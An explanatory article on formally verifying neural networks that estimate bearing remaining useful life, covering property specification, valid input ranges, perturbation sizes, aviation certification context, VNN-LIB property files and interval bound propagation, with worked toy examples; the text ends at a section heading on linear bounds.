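# Robustness verification of neural prognostic models under input perturbations beyond their valid range

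## Neural prognostic models and what it means to verify one

A neural prognostic model is a neural network that uses a record of sensor readings to estimate how long a machine part will last. Engineers build such models for bearings, pumps, batteries and aircraft engines so that maintenance crews can replace a part shortly before it fails, rather than on a fixed date or after a breakdown. Verifying such a model means proving mathematically that its estimate stays within stated limits whenever its inputs change by no more than a stated amount. The proof must cover every such change, whereas ordinary testing tries only some of them. Noise can change an input slightly, and a broken sensor can change it enough to push it outside its valid range, which is the interval of values that the designers specified for it.

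### Remaining useful life and condition indicators

The model outputs a part's remaining useful life (RUL), the time or number of cycles left before it needs repair or replacement. ISO's *Condition monitoring and diagnostics of machine systems* (2025), the international standard on prognostics, defines RUL as the time remaining before a system's health drops below a defined failure level. For a ball bearing, the choice of that level is not obvious. *A Primer on Vibrational Ball Bearing Feature Generation* (Tom, 2015), written for the US Army Research Laboratory, describes how tiny cracks grow in the metal until a flake breaks away and leaves a pit, called a spall. The first spall is the start of a fault, but the bearing does not always need to be replaced immediately. Some researchers still measure RUL to the first spall, so two teams can give different figures for the same bearing without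 either being wrong.

Designers have long used the formula L10 = (C/P)^p to calculate bearing life in millions of revolutions. C is the bearing's load rating, P is the load it carries, and p is 3 for ball bearings, so doubling the load on a ball bearing cuts its life to an eighth. Ninety percent of a large group of identical bearings will last at least this long. The formula is useful for choosing a bearing from a catalogue, but it is little help in deciding whether the one in the gearbox today belongs to the other ten percent, which requires measuring the bearing itself.

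Engineers usually measure vibration with an accelerometer, which turns it into an electrical signal. The raw signal rarely shows the bearing's state directly, so they use it to compute condition indicators, which are numbers that track wear. *Condition Indicators for Monitoring, Fault Detection, and Prediction*, a page in MathWorks' software documentation, gives the mean of a signal over time as a simple example. Common indicators for bearings include the root mean square, which measures the overall strength of the vibration, and the crest factor, which divides the highest peak by the root mean square and so picks out sharp knocks.

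A single reading of one indicator can mislead. Tom explains that a fresh spall has sharp edges, and the vibration when the balls first strike them may make the fault look quite severe. The balls then wear the edges round, but the bearing has not recovered, even if the indicator falls. This is a good reason to give the model several indicators and some history of each.

A model that overestimates a component's remaining life can delay the repair until after the component fails. Suppose a bearing has 60 hours left, the model estimates 89, and the next maintenance slot is 75 hours away. The crew leaves the bearing in, and it fails 15 hours before the slot. If the estimate is too low, the crew scraps a bearing that is still usable and takes the machine out of service to do so. Overestimates are normally the greater safety concern, while underestimates reduce the savings that make prognostics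 attractive. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) attributes those savings to longer service intervals and to doing maintenance only when a component's condition calls for it.

### From a window of readings to one number

The input to the network is a time window, which is a table with one row per indicator and one column per time step. Six indicators over the last twenty steps make a table of 120 numbers. When a new reading arrives, the window slides forward by one column and the network computes a new estimate. *Remaining Useful Life Prediction of Aircraft Engines* notes a drawback of fixed windows, that the calculation leaves out any history older than the window. Some models also take in the flight phase or the operating environment.

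Engineers usually rescale the rows first. MathWorks' *Remaining Useful Life Estimation Using Convolutional Neural Network*, a worked example on engine data, removes features that carry no usable information about failure and rescales the rest to a mean of zero and a variance of one.

The calculation then runs in layers. A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, each a small grid of weights. The layer moves a filter along the time axis, and at every position it multiplies the weights by the readings underneath and adds up the products. A filter might give a large sum wherever the crest factor climbs over three steps in a row, for instance. Nobody designs these filters by hand; training sets their weights. Each sum then passes through the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

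ReLU(s) = max(0, s)

Fully connected layers follow a few such layers. Each unit in them takes a weighted sum of all the previous layer's outputs. For a list of inputs z, a table of weights W and a list of constants b, the layer computes s = Wz + b and outputs ReLU(s). The last layer normally skips the ReLU and has a single output, the RUL in hours or cycles. This is a regression network because its output is a quantity, not a category. Babu, Zhao and Li (2016) proposed convolutional regression for RUL, arguing that many existing methods were linear and could not capture the complex relation between sensor data and remaining life.

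Training requires records of parts whose lifetimes are known. Each window in a record is labeled with the part's remaining life at that moment, and training adjusts the network's weights until its estimates come close to these labels.

ReLU matters for everything that follows, because it makes the network piecewise linear. Each unit is either off (output zero) or on (output equal to its input), and as long as no unit switches, the estimate changes along a straight line or a flat plane. All the bending happens where units switch. A toy network with one input and four ReLU units is enough to see how this can go wrong. Let x be a vibration indicator with a valid range from 0 to 1, and let the estimate in hours be

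f(x) = 100 − 80·ReLU(x) + 3000·ReLU(x − 0.50) − 6000·ReLU(x − 0.51) + 3000·ReLU(x − 0.52)

The first two terms give a sensible straight line, from 100 hours for a quiet bearing down to 20 for a loud one. The other three cancel out everywhere except between 0.50 and 0.52, where they add a narrow spike.

### Why accuracy on test data leaves the question open

The standard check on a trained model is to run it on records held back from training and measure the error. Suppose the true RUL of these toy bearings is exactly 100 − 80x, and the test records lie at 0.48, 0.50, 0.52 and so on. The network's estimates are correct for all of them, so its test error is zero. But at 0.51 it estimates 89.2 hours when the true value is 59.2. A disturbance of 0.01 in the reading of a bearing with 60 hours left (x = 0.50) is therefore enough to make it appear that the bearing will last until a maintenance slot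 75 hours away.

The spike is deliberate, and real networks are not this tidy. But training corrects the estimate only at the recorded windows, and a test set samples more windows of the same sort, so neither determines what the network outputs in the gaps between them. Noisy sensors do produce readings in those gaps. *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis* (Pal, Manzanas Lopez and Johnson, 2023) notes that noise can enter while a sensor is transmitting, and that sometimes even the sensor's supplier does not know its source.

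There may be no records outside the valid range, but the network still returns a number because it can compute a weighted sum for any input. At x = 1.3, a reading that a loose accelerometer might produce, the toy network's estimate is minus 4 hours. This error is easy to spot because a life can't be negative, but a wrong estimate that looked plausible would not be.

Running more tests is not enough for verification. For a model with 120 inputs, testing every combination of their highest and lowest permitted values would take 2^120 windows, more than 10^36. Even those tests could miss the worst case, which may lie between the extremes. Between 0.48 and 0.52, the toy network gives 61.6 hours at one end and 58.4 at the other, both harmless, but its output spikes in the middle.

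*A comprehensive review and evaluation framework for data-driven prognostics* (Salinas-Camus, Goebel and Eleftheroglou, 2025) finds that recent prognostics research has concentrated on minimising prediction error. It argues that, to be suitable for maintenance decisions, a model also has to stay reliable across varied conditions and measure its own uncertainty.

### Properties, counterexamples and verifiers

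Verification starts from a property, a precise statement of the form "for all inputs in this set, the output lies in that set". For the toy bearing, the property could be that the estimated RUL lies within 10 hours of the original 60 for every reading within 0.02 of the recorded 0.50. "The estimate should be reliable" is not a property because it doesn't specify a set of inputs or a set of outputs.

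A counterexample is a concrete permitted input for which the network breaks the property. Here the reading 0.51 is one, because it is within 0.02 of the recorded value and moves the estimate by 29.2 hours. Properties and counterexamples are two sides of one question, and *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) writes the problem down from the counterexample's side. With D for the set of permitted inputs and S for the set of acceptable outputs, the question becomes

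does an x in D exist for which f(x) is not in S?

An input in D that violates the property is a counterexample. If there are no counterexamples, the property holds for every input in D, including the uncountably many that will never be tested.

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a property and tries to determine whether the network satisfies the property. For the toy network, it should return a counterexample if the limit is 10 hours, such as 0.51 or another reading on the spike, and a proof if the limit is 40 hours.

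How far to trust a verifier's answer depends on whether the verifier is sound and whether it is complete. A sound verifier never proves a false property, so it will never certify the 10-hour limit for the toy bearing. A complete verifier, given enough time, ends with either a proof or a reading that breaks the limit, for any bearing network in its scope and any limit. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound but incomplete. A program that tries a thousand random readings and declares the property proved if none of them breaks it always gives an answer, but it is unsound because it will eventually miss a narrow enough spike and certify a dangerous bearing model.

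For ReLU networks, a verifier can be both sound and complete, at least in principle. Each unit has two states, so the network has finitely many linear pieces, and on any one piece the question reduces to a routine calculation. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, is one such verifier. According to its developers' entry in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the output bounds it computes always contain every output the network can reach, and for ReLU networks it always reaches a true or false result given enough time. That time can be very long because the number of pieces can double with every added unit. A verifier that hits its time limit leaves the property undecided.

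Soundness is the harder of the two to do without, because a false proof is difficult to catch, whereas anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once on that input. The scoring in the yearly competition that Ladner and colleagues describe reflects this. A correct answer earns 10 points, an undecided one earns none, and a wrong one loses 150. When two tools disagree, the one reporting a violation has to supply an input that produces it.

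Verification does not replace accuracy testing, either, because a proof covers only the property that was specified. A network that outputs 500 hours for every window, whatever the state of the bearing, would satisfy any limit on how far a disturbance may move the estimate, but it would be useless for prognosis.

### Where the subject came from

The pressure for such proofs came largely from aviation, where manufacturers must show certification authorities that aircraft software meets its requirements and has no unintended behaviour. For conventional software, engineers trace each piece of code to a requirement and measure how much of the code their tests run. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), a talk from the aircraft equipment maker Collins Aerospace, explains why both methods fail for neural networks. Engineers cannot trace a trained network's weights to requirements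 because individual weights do not correspond to design decisions. Coverage is a poor measure because a few inputs can run every line of a program that mostly multiplies matrices, so tests can reach full coverage and still miss unintended behaviour between those inputs.

Collins had a suitable test case, a convolutional network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. The company contributed a version of it to the 2022 verification competition. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*, by Müller, Brix and colleagues (2022), reports that eleven teams took part. *Benchmark*, by Kirov and Rollini (2024), describes the public package of trained models, test data and example properties. The package was still in use at the 2026 competition, with three networks of different sizes.

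In April 2023 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins published the results of ForMuLA, a joint project that used the bearing estimator as its practical case. The estimator was a fairly low-risk choice because its output is used for maintenance on the ground. EASA's summary, *IPC Project ForMuLA*, concludes that mathematical proof methods can help to show that a trained model meets certification objectives, including how it behaves when its inputs are disturbed, but that the tools need further development before they can handle larger models with many inputs. *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini et al., 2024) addresses part of that difficulty by replacing requirements on the whole input space with properties around individual test data points.

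## Specifying the test: valid range, perturbation and allowed output change

Before running a verifier, the user has to define the property to be verified by choosing a valid range for each input, a perturbation around each test point (a recorded input window at the centre of the test) and a limit on how much the estimate may change. The verifier can't detect a bad choice, because a proof can be mathematically correct even if it covers the wrong interval.

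### Setting the valid range

Engineers can take an input's valid range from the sensor's specification, physical limits or the training data, and these sources often give different ranges. For example, if the input is the root mean square of a bearing's vibration, the accelerometer might measure up to 50 g (1 g is the acceleration of gravity), the machine might shut down at 20 g, and the training records might run from 0.3 to 6 g. The valid range could then be 0 to 50 g, 0 to 20 g or 0.3 to 6 g. A reading of 8 g would be outside only the range taken from the training data.

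The choice of range determines what the model has to do at 8 g. If the range ends at 20 g, the estimate has to be accurate at 8 g, even though the training data contained no values that high. If the range ends at 6 g, the estimate may only need to stay within cautious limits. The narrower range is easier to satisfy, but it depends on which bearings happened to be in the training set. A new bearing that runs at 0.2 g would count as abnormal only because no training bearing was that quiet. Errors in the data can also make the range too wide, as when a mix-up of units in one file leaves a value of 70 g, which is more than the sensor can measure.

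Aviation guidance starts from the requirement. EASA uses the term operational design domain for the conditions in which a machine-learning component must work as expected, and *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) adds that the domain also guides data collection. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), a standard on formal methods for neural networks, requires clearly defined attributes for the domain and says that the training data should represent the inputs the network will receive in use. Under this approach, the range from 6 to 20 g is a gap in the data, and the team has to collect more recordings from badly worn bearings or narrow the domain. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) instead characterises the domain from data. A team can combine the two approaches by setting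 the limits from the requirement and then checking whether it has enough records near each end.

Meaningful limits are fairly easy to define for condition indicators because each one has a meaning of its own. An engineer can interpret a crest factor of 12, and can rule out one below 1 because the highest peak is never smaller than the root mean square. ISO/IEC note that limits are harder to define when individual inputs have no such meaning, as with the pixels of an image.

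### Choosing what to perturb, and by how much

The fault that the test is meant to represent should determine which entries of the window to perturb. Electrical noise slightly disturbs every reading. A lost transmission spoils a single time step, while a loose accelerometer corrupts every indicator that depends on it from the moment it comes loose. Pal and colleagues sort such cases into four patterns, according to whether the noise affects one feature or all of them, and one time step or all of them. Some inputs should probably stay fixed. The flight phase, for example, is a category, so it cannot be increased by 5%.

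With a sliding window of twenty steps, a bad reading enters in the newest column and stays in the input for twenty estimates, moving back one column each time. A test that perturbs only the newest column covers only the first of those estimates.

Noise also enters the raw vibration signal, whereas the network's inputs are indicators, so the tester has to work out how a given amount of noise changes the indicators, which can be hard to do exactly. Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025) had this problem in *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm*, with a network that detects faults in satellites' reaction wheels, the spinning wheels that turn the craft. No available tool could formally analyse their processing code, so they perturbed each record ten times, ran the code on the ten copies, and took the lowest and highest value of each resulting input as its limits.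 Another perturbed copy could fall outside those limits, so a proof that holds within them may not cover all the noise.

The perturbation size δ can be a share of the current value, a share of the valid range or an absolute amount. For an indicator with a valid range from 0 to 1, the three give quite different tests:

| Recorded value | δ = 10% of the value | δ = 10% of the range | δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
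| 0.00 | 0.00 only | −0.10 to 0.10 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| 0.02 | 0.018 to 0.022 | −0.08 to 0.12 | −0.03 to 0.07 |
| 0.50 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 0.95 | 0.855 to 1.045 | 0.85 to 1.05 | 0.90 to 1.00 |

A 10% change moves a reading of 0.02 by only 0.002. If the sensor's ordinary noise is 0.01, real disturbances are five times larger than the ones tested. At a reading of exactly zero, the interval contains only the recorded value, so every network passes. Indicators of vibration strength tend to be low while a bearing is healthy, so percentages give the weakest tests early in its life. Standardising a feature to a mean of zero makes the problem worse, because 10% of the scaled value is then almost nothing for any reading near the average, however large the raw reading was.

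Percentages are common all the same. Pal and colleagues perturb features by a percentage of their actual values, and Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, a talk on networks that stand in for slower engineering calculations, draws the permitted inputs as a box of 5% around the recorded one. A percentage suits a gain error, where an amplifier multiplies every reading by the same wrong factor. Electrical noise does not shrink along with the reading, so an absolute amount fits it better. Longuet and colleagues scale their random noise to the amplitude of the signal, which means a quiet reading can receive as much noise as a loud one. A specification can also combine the two kinds of error:

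δᵢ = a·|xᵢ| + b

Here xᵢ is the recorded value of input i, a covers the gain error, and b covers the noise. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.01, including b increases the perturbation at xᵢ = 0.02 from 0.002 to 0.012.

### Inside the valid range and beyond it

Write lᵢ and uᵢ for the lower and upper limits of input i. The perturbed set around a test point x contains every window x′ for which

xᵢ − δᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ for every input i.

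The test goes beyond the valid range if this set contains a value outside the interval from lᵢ to uᵢ, that is, if xᵢ + δᵢ > uᵢ or xᵢ − δᵢ < lᵢ for at least one input. This depends on where xᵢ lies in the range as well as on the size of the perturbation. With a range from 0 to 1, a perturbation of 0.4 around 0.5 stays inside, whereas a perturbation of 0.05 around 0.98 crosses the upper limit.

A set that crosses the limit usually also contains many normal inputs. For example, the set around 0.98 runs from 0.93 to 1.03, and most of that interval is valid. If the verifier returns a counterexample at 0.95, the network has failed on a normal reading, and the failure can't be attributed to a broken sensor. An engineer who wants to test only abnormal values can restrict the input to values above 1 and up to 1.03.

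A window can also be physically impossible even when every value in it is within its valid range. Suppose a network takes the highest peak, the root mean square and the crest factor (the peak divided by the root mean square) as inputs, with recorded values of 6 g, 2 g and 3. Perturbing only the peak might give 7 g, 2 g and 3. Each value is within its range, but no vibration signal could produce all three, because the crest factor would have to be 3.5. Perturbations that treat the inputs as independent routinely generate such windows. Perturbing time steps independently can likewise make a heavy gearbox appear to cool by 30 degrees in a second and then warm up again.

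A proof for the whole box also covers the windows that can occur, since they are part of the box. A counterexample has to be checked, because it may be one of the windows that cannot. If it is, the engineer can add the missing relation to the property, but a tool that accepts only linear constraints will reject this relation because it multiplies two inputs. A window that violates the relation may still be possible if a fault corrupts one of the three indicators after the software has calculated it.

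### What "stability" and "robustness" mean

Terms for these tests vary between documents. Cofer distinguishes three possible sources of unintended behaviour. Generalisation concerns new inputs inside the operational design domain that fall between the training points. Stability concerns whether a small perturbation around a training point can cause a large change in the output. Robustness concerns inputs near the boundary of the domain, which Cofer compares to the abnormal inputs in the robustness tests of DO-178C, the standard for airborne software.

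EASA's *Concept Paper*, its guidance for less autonomous machine-learning applications, divides the topic differently. EASA says its objectives cover the stability of both the learning algorithm and the trained model. A learning algorithm is stable if slightly different training data lead to nearly the same model, which is separate from how one trained model responds to noise. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, describe robustness in EASA's guidance as including both resilience to small perturbations and behaviour in adverse or off-nominal situations. Cofer's own slides divide this meaning between two terms.

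The draft standard ED-324/ARP6983 is closer to Cofer. The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International are writing it as guidance for aircraft systems that contain machine learning. Longuet and colleagues note that it uses "stability" for what researchers often call local robustness. Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues also prefer "local stability" in their Airbus study, *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (2024). The standard's wording may not be final. SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) described a seventh draft, with about 1,800 comments from the first ballot still to work through and publication planned for June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) listed the standard as still under development.

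ISO/IEC 24029-2:2023 defines robustness broadly, as the ability to maintain a level of performance under varying conditions. Stability is one of several robustness properties, defined as the extent to which the output stays the same when the inputs change. A draft of the next part of the standard defines stability more strictly, as the ability to produce "invariant output" under specified perturbations. The stricter definition suits a classifier, whose label either changes or does not. A regression network needs a tolerance, because an estimate of remaining life nearly always changes a little. It also needs some of the opposite quality, which ISO/IEC 24029-2 calls sensitivity, because the estimate should fall when an indicator rises due to bearing wear.

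*Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* warns in a note that none of these meanings of stability is the one used in control theory. In that field, a stable system settles after a disturbance, but a network that maps one window to one number has no state that changes over time and could settle.

From here on, "stability" means a bounded change in the output under small perturbations of normal inputs, and "robustness" means acceptable behaviour under abnormal inputs, at or beyond the edge of the valid range. Cofer draws roughly the same distinction. "Robustness verification" is still the usual name for verifying both, and much of what Pal and colleagues call robustness is stability by this definition.

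### How far the estimate may move

The same formula serves for stability and robustness. Pal and colleagues write it as

if ‖x′ − x‖∞ < δ, then ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖∞ < ε

where x is the recorded window, x′ the disturbed one and f the network. The sign ‖·‖∞ stands for the largest absolute value in a list, so the first half limits the change in every reading to less than δ. An RUL network has a single output, and the second half simply limits the change in the estimate to less than ε, the allowed deviation. One δ for all inputs makes sense only when they share a scale. Otherwise each input needs its own δᵢ.

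ISO/IEC distinguish a closed form of the stability question, whether the variation stays under a given threshold, from an open form, how large the stable domain is. The open form often gives a more useful answer. The toy bearing's estimate has a narrow spike just above the recorded reading of 0.50, so the answer to the closed question with δ = 0.02 and ε = 10 hours is "no". For the open question, the estimate climbs by 2,920 hours per unit of the indicator above 0.50, so an increase of about 0.0034 in the reading raises it by 10 hours. An engineer can compare that increase with the noise given in the sensor's data sheet.

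The formula measures deviation from the unperturbed estimate f(x), which may be wrong. Suppose a bearing has 50 hours left, the network estimates 60, and ε is 10. A perturbed estimate of just under 70 passes, although it is almost 20 hours too high. The alternative is to measure from the true remaining life r and require |f(x′) − r| < ε. The maintenance crew cares about this error, but the requirement mixes accuracy with stability. In this example, the network would fail even without a perturbation, because its original estimate is already off by 10 hours. The requirement also works only for records of parts that ran to failure, because otherwise r is unknown.

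One inequality connects the two choices:

|f(x′) − r| ≤ |f(x′) − f(x)| + |f(x) − r|

The error under disturbance is at most the deviation plus the ordinary error. A team can therefore bound it by proving the δ-ε property and adding ε to the test error measured at the same point. This is valid for noise because a noisy sensor does not change how worn the bearing is. But if x′ represents a bearing that really vibrates more, its remaining life is probably different too, and r no longer applies.

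A fixed ε of 10 hours is too strict early in a component's life, when the estimate is 500 hours, and too loose to be useful near the end, when it is 12. A proportional limit, such as 10% of the estimate, corrects this but has the same problem near zero as a percentage perturbation. It allows a change of only 1.2 hours at an estimate of 12 hours, and becomes impossible to meet as the estimate approaches zero. Using the larger of a fixed minimum and a proportional limit, such as 3 hours and 10% of the estimate, avoids both problems. The fixed minimum should be based on the maintenance schedule. If crews can only act once a day, there is little point in failing a network because its estimate moved by 40 minutes.

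The limits do not have to be symmetrical, either. Overestimates are the greater danger, so a team might allow the estimate to rise by 5 hours and fall by 15. Ducoffe's notation suits this because it gives each test point a lower limit l(x) and an upper limit u(x). For a network with one output, the requirement is that

max( f(z) − u(x), l(x) − f(z) ) ≤ 0

for every permitted input z. The expression on the left is negative while the estimate is inside the band and positive once it leaves, so a verifier only has to find out whether its largest value exceeds zero. A purely one-sided requirement drops the lower limit. It will accept a network whose estimate collapses to zero at the slightest noise, which is safe in a narrow sense but would have crews replacing good bearings.

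### Monotonicity and if-then limits

The δ-ε property ignores the direction of a change. An engineer may want to require that more vibration never lengthens the estimate. For a single input and a test point x, this is a monotonicity property:

if x ≤ x′ ≤ x + δ, then f(x′) ≤ f(x)
if x − δ ≤ x′ ≤ x, then f(x′) ≥ f(x)

Pal and colleagues give these conditions for an estimate that should fall as the input rises. Their version begins "for every x′ there is a δ". Taken literally, this is true of every network, because for any x′ above x one can pick a δ too small to reach x′. The requirement can rule out a network only if the engineer fixes δ first. The toy network then fails because of its spike.

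A monotonicity test still needs a limit on deviation, because a network could pass even if its prediction dropped from 300 hours to 5 on a tiny increase in vibration. Monotonicity should also not be required of every input. A falling crest factor, for instance, may only mean that a spall's edges have worn down. The sensible requirement is partial monotonicity, which covers only the inputs with a known direction of effect. The term has another meaning in this field. Pal and colleagues also use it for a health indicator that steadily rises or falls as the part approaches failure. That is a property of the data, and it can hold even if the network responds to the indicator in the wrong direction.

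An if-then range property puts absolute limits on the output. Longuet and colleagues give the general form that verification tools accept:

for every x in I, if P(x) holds and f(x) = y, then Q(y) holds

I is the set of inputs, P is a condition on the input, and Q is a condition on the output. For a bearing, the property might be "if the root mean square has been above 0.8 for the last five steps, the estimate is at most 40 hours". A network that always outputs 500 hours passes the δ-ε property but fails this one on any badly worn bearing. But the engineer has to know enough about bearings to defend the 40 hours, whereas the δ-ε property needs only the network's own estimate as a reference.

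If-then properties are particularly useful beyond the valid range, where there may be no recorded life to compare with. A requirement could be "if the reading is between 1 and 1.3, the estimate is between 0 and 20 hours". Under this requirement, an estimate from a broken sensor must be possible and low enough to prompt an inspection, but it need not be accurate. The toy network meets the upper limit but violates the lower one, because its estimate turns negative above 1.25.

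### From every input to selected test points

An engineer ideally wants a global property, which holds over the whole domain. The global version of the δ-ε property covers every pair of windows less than δ apart. Both windows vary, so a verification tool has to analyse two copies of the network at once. A local property fixes x at a test point, so f(x) is a known number and the tool has to analyse only one copy, over a small box of inputs instead of the whole domain.

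*Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* makes this reduction for Collins's bearing estimator. Each guarantee therefore holds only inside its box. ISO/IEC identify this as the drawback of local properties, because a proof for one sample does not extend to the others.

The toy network demonstrates the loss. Suppose the test points are 0.45, 0.49, 0.53 and 0.57, with δ = 0.005 and ε = 10. All four tests pass with a deviation of 0.4 hours each, but none of their intervals reaches the spike between 0.50 and 0.52. With δ = 0.02 the four intervals meet, and the test at 0.49 fails because its interval now reaches 0.51. If all four wider tests had passed, the local proofs would together have covered the whole range from 0.43 to 0.59. The guarantee across that range would be slightly weaker, because the estimates for two readings in the same interval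 can each differ from the centre's estimate by almost ε in opposite directions, and so from each other by almost 2ε.

With many inputs, the boxes do not come close to meeting. If each box extends 5% of the valid range to either side, it covers at most a tenth of the range of each input. With 120 inputs, one box therefore covers at most 10⁻¹²⁰ of the domain, and a million boxes cover at most 10⁻¹¹⁴. These fractions overstate the problem, because real bearings produce only a small part of the windows that the ranges permit. The important quantity is how many future windows will fall inside or very close to a box, which volume does not measure. In a note, the Collins team acknowledges that the question is open and leaves both empirical evidence for the reduction and analytical bounds on the approximation to future work.

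The usefulness of the verification therefore depends heavily on which test points the team uses. Records from machines in service contain far more healthy bearings than failing ones, so a random selection would mostly yield proofs about healthy bearings, which are of little concern. It seems better to choose points from each stage of a bearing's life, with extra points near failure and near the limits of the valid range.

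With few inputs, a team can avoid the reduction and partition the whole domain into boxes that touch. The networks in MathWorks' *Verify Local Robustness of ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, which help unmanned aircraft avoid collisions, have five inputs describing the positions and speeds of two aircraft. Ten intervals per input make 100,000 boxes, which is a lot of work but possible, whereas 120 inputs would make 10¹²⁰. Cofer similarly sees near-term prospects for networks with a small number of well-defined scalar inputs, each with a minimum and a maximum. For some of these simple systems, Cofer also suggests rounding each input to the nearest value in the training set, so that spikes in the network's output between those values cannot affect its estimates.

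Besides size, another obstacle is that a partition requires an acceptable output for each box, and the window at the middle of a box may never have been recorded, leaving no true remaining life to compare against. If-then properties avoid this problem because their limits come from engineering knowledge. *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods*, another Collins talk, by Clavière, presents a method for bounding a network's error on unseen inputs. Such bounds are usually statistical and hold only with a stated level of confidence, but this one is mathematically guaranteed.

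### Writing the property for a tool

Many verifiers read properties in VNN-LIB, a text format for the verification of neural networks. The file contains the negation of the property, so it describes a counterexample, a permitted input with a forbidden output. For the toy bearing at 0.50, with δ = 0.02 and ε = 10, the file in the first version of the format reads:

```
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)

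(assert (>= X_0 0.48))
(assert (<= X_0 0.52))

(assert (or (and (>= Y_0 70.0))
            (and (<= Y_0 50.0))))
```

X_0 is the input and Y_0 is the output. The first two assertions describe the perturbed set, and the last one describes a violation, which is an estimate at least 10 hours too high or too low. The network is in a separate file. If the tool returns "sat", for satisfiable, it has found a counterexample, such as an input of 0.51. If it returns "unsat", no such input exists and the property holds. People new to the format easily confuse the two results, because "satisfied" suggests that the property holds.

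Someone first has to run the network on the recorded window to get the value 60, then write the limits 60 + 10 and 60 − 10 into the file as the constants 70 and 50. A window of 120 inputs needs 120 declarations and 240 bounds, in the order the network expects, so engineers normally generate the files with a script.

Marabou, the verifier that Longuet and colleagues use, negates the property and searches for an input that satisfies the negation. Their classifier sorts each record into one of four classes, so each test needs three queries, one for each wrong class. An RUL estimator needs at most two, one for "too high" and one for "too low", and a one-sided limit needs only the "too high" query.

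Files in this format normally use only ≥ and ≤, so an estimate of exactly 70 counts as a violation. This agrees with the strict "less than ε" in the formula from Pal and colleagues, and it hardly matters for a deviation limit. In a monotonicity test, however, the forbidden output would be Y_0 ≥ 60. The recorded window already gives exactly 60, so the tool would report a counterexample for every network, including a perfect one. The usual remedy is to add a small margin, such as Y_0 ≥ 60.001.

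If engineers standardise the inputs before they reach the network, the bounds in the file must also use the standardised scale. For an indicator with a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.20, the interval from 0.48 to 0.52 becomes 0.4 to 0.6. If the file kept the raw numbers, the tool would test only readings between 0.496 and 0.504, a fifth of the intended width. Its result would be correct for those readings, but the test would be much easier to pass than the intended one.

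## How a verifier bounds the output and searches for counterexamples

Once a verifier has loaded the network and the property file, it can calculate limits that the estimate cannot exceed and compare them with the limits in the property, which may prove that the property holds. It can also search for a permitted input that breaks the property, which is called falsification. Most tools do both.

A network with two inputs is small enough to check by hand. Let x₁ and x₂ be condition indicators, each with a valid range from 0 to 1, and let

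h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
y = 100 − 50·h₁ + 25·h₂

where y is the estimated life in hours. At the test point (0.8, 0.6), h₁ is 0.4 and h₂ is 0.2, so the estimate is 100 − 20 + 5 = 85 hours. Take δ = 0.15 and an allowed deviation of 16 hours. Then x₁ runs from 0.65 to 0.95 and x₂ from 0.45 to 0.75, all inside the valid range, and the verifier has to prove that the estimate stays between 69 and 101 hours.

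### Interval propagation

The cheapest method replaces every number in the calculation with an interval and works through the network layer by layer. The lowest value of a weighted sum comes from pairing each positive weight with the lower end of its input and each negative weight with the upper end. Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017), in *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*, give the rule for the sum s that enters a unit:

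Lo(s) = Σⱼ min( wⱼ·Lo(xⱼ), wⱼ·Up(xⱼ) )
Up(s) = Σⱼ max( wⱼ·Lo(xⱼ), wⱼ·Up(xⱼ) )

Lo and Up are the lower and upper ends of an interval, and the constant term counts as an input fixed at 1. The ReLU then replaces any negative end with zero.

In the example, the sum s₁ = x₁ + x₂ − 1 runs from 0.10 to 0.70, and s₂ = x₁ − x₂ runs from −0.10 to 0.50. After the ReLUs, h₁ lies between 0.10 and 0.70 and h₂ between 0 and 0.50. The highest estimate combines the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂, and the lowest does the opposite:

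highest: 100 − 50·0.10 + 25·0.50 = 107.5
lowest: 100 − 50·0.70 + 25·0 = 65

These bounds allow the estimate to rise by 22.5 hours or fall by 20, so they cannot prove a limit of 16.

The intervals for h₁ and h₂ are exact, and the error enters only when the last line combines them as if the two units did not share their inputs. h₁ is 0.10 only when x₁ is 0.65, and h₂ is 0.50 only when x₁ is 0.95, so no reading can produce both values. At x₁ = 0.65 and x₂ = 0.45, where h₁ is 0.10, h₂ is 0.20 and the estimate is 100. At the opposite corner, (0.95, 0.75), h₂ is again 0.20 and the estimate is 70, five hours above the calculated minimum. The methods below confirm that 70 and 100 are the true extremes, so the worst deviation is 15 hours and the property holds.

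The range from 65 to 107.5 is an over-approximation, a set that contains every reachable output and possibly others. The method is sound because if this set stays within the limits, so does every reachable output. The reachable outputs may still be within the limits even if the set is not. The excess tends to build up in deep networks because each layer starts from intervals that are already too wide.

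Interval propagation takes roughly as much computation as running the network twice. Even when its bounds are too loose for a proof, they can show that certain units stay on or stay off for all permitted inputs. Here s₁ is always positive, so h₁ equals s₁ throughout the box. Only h₂ is undecided, meaning that it is on for some permitted inputs and off for others.

### Linear bounds and the CROWN family

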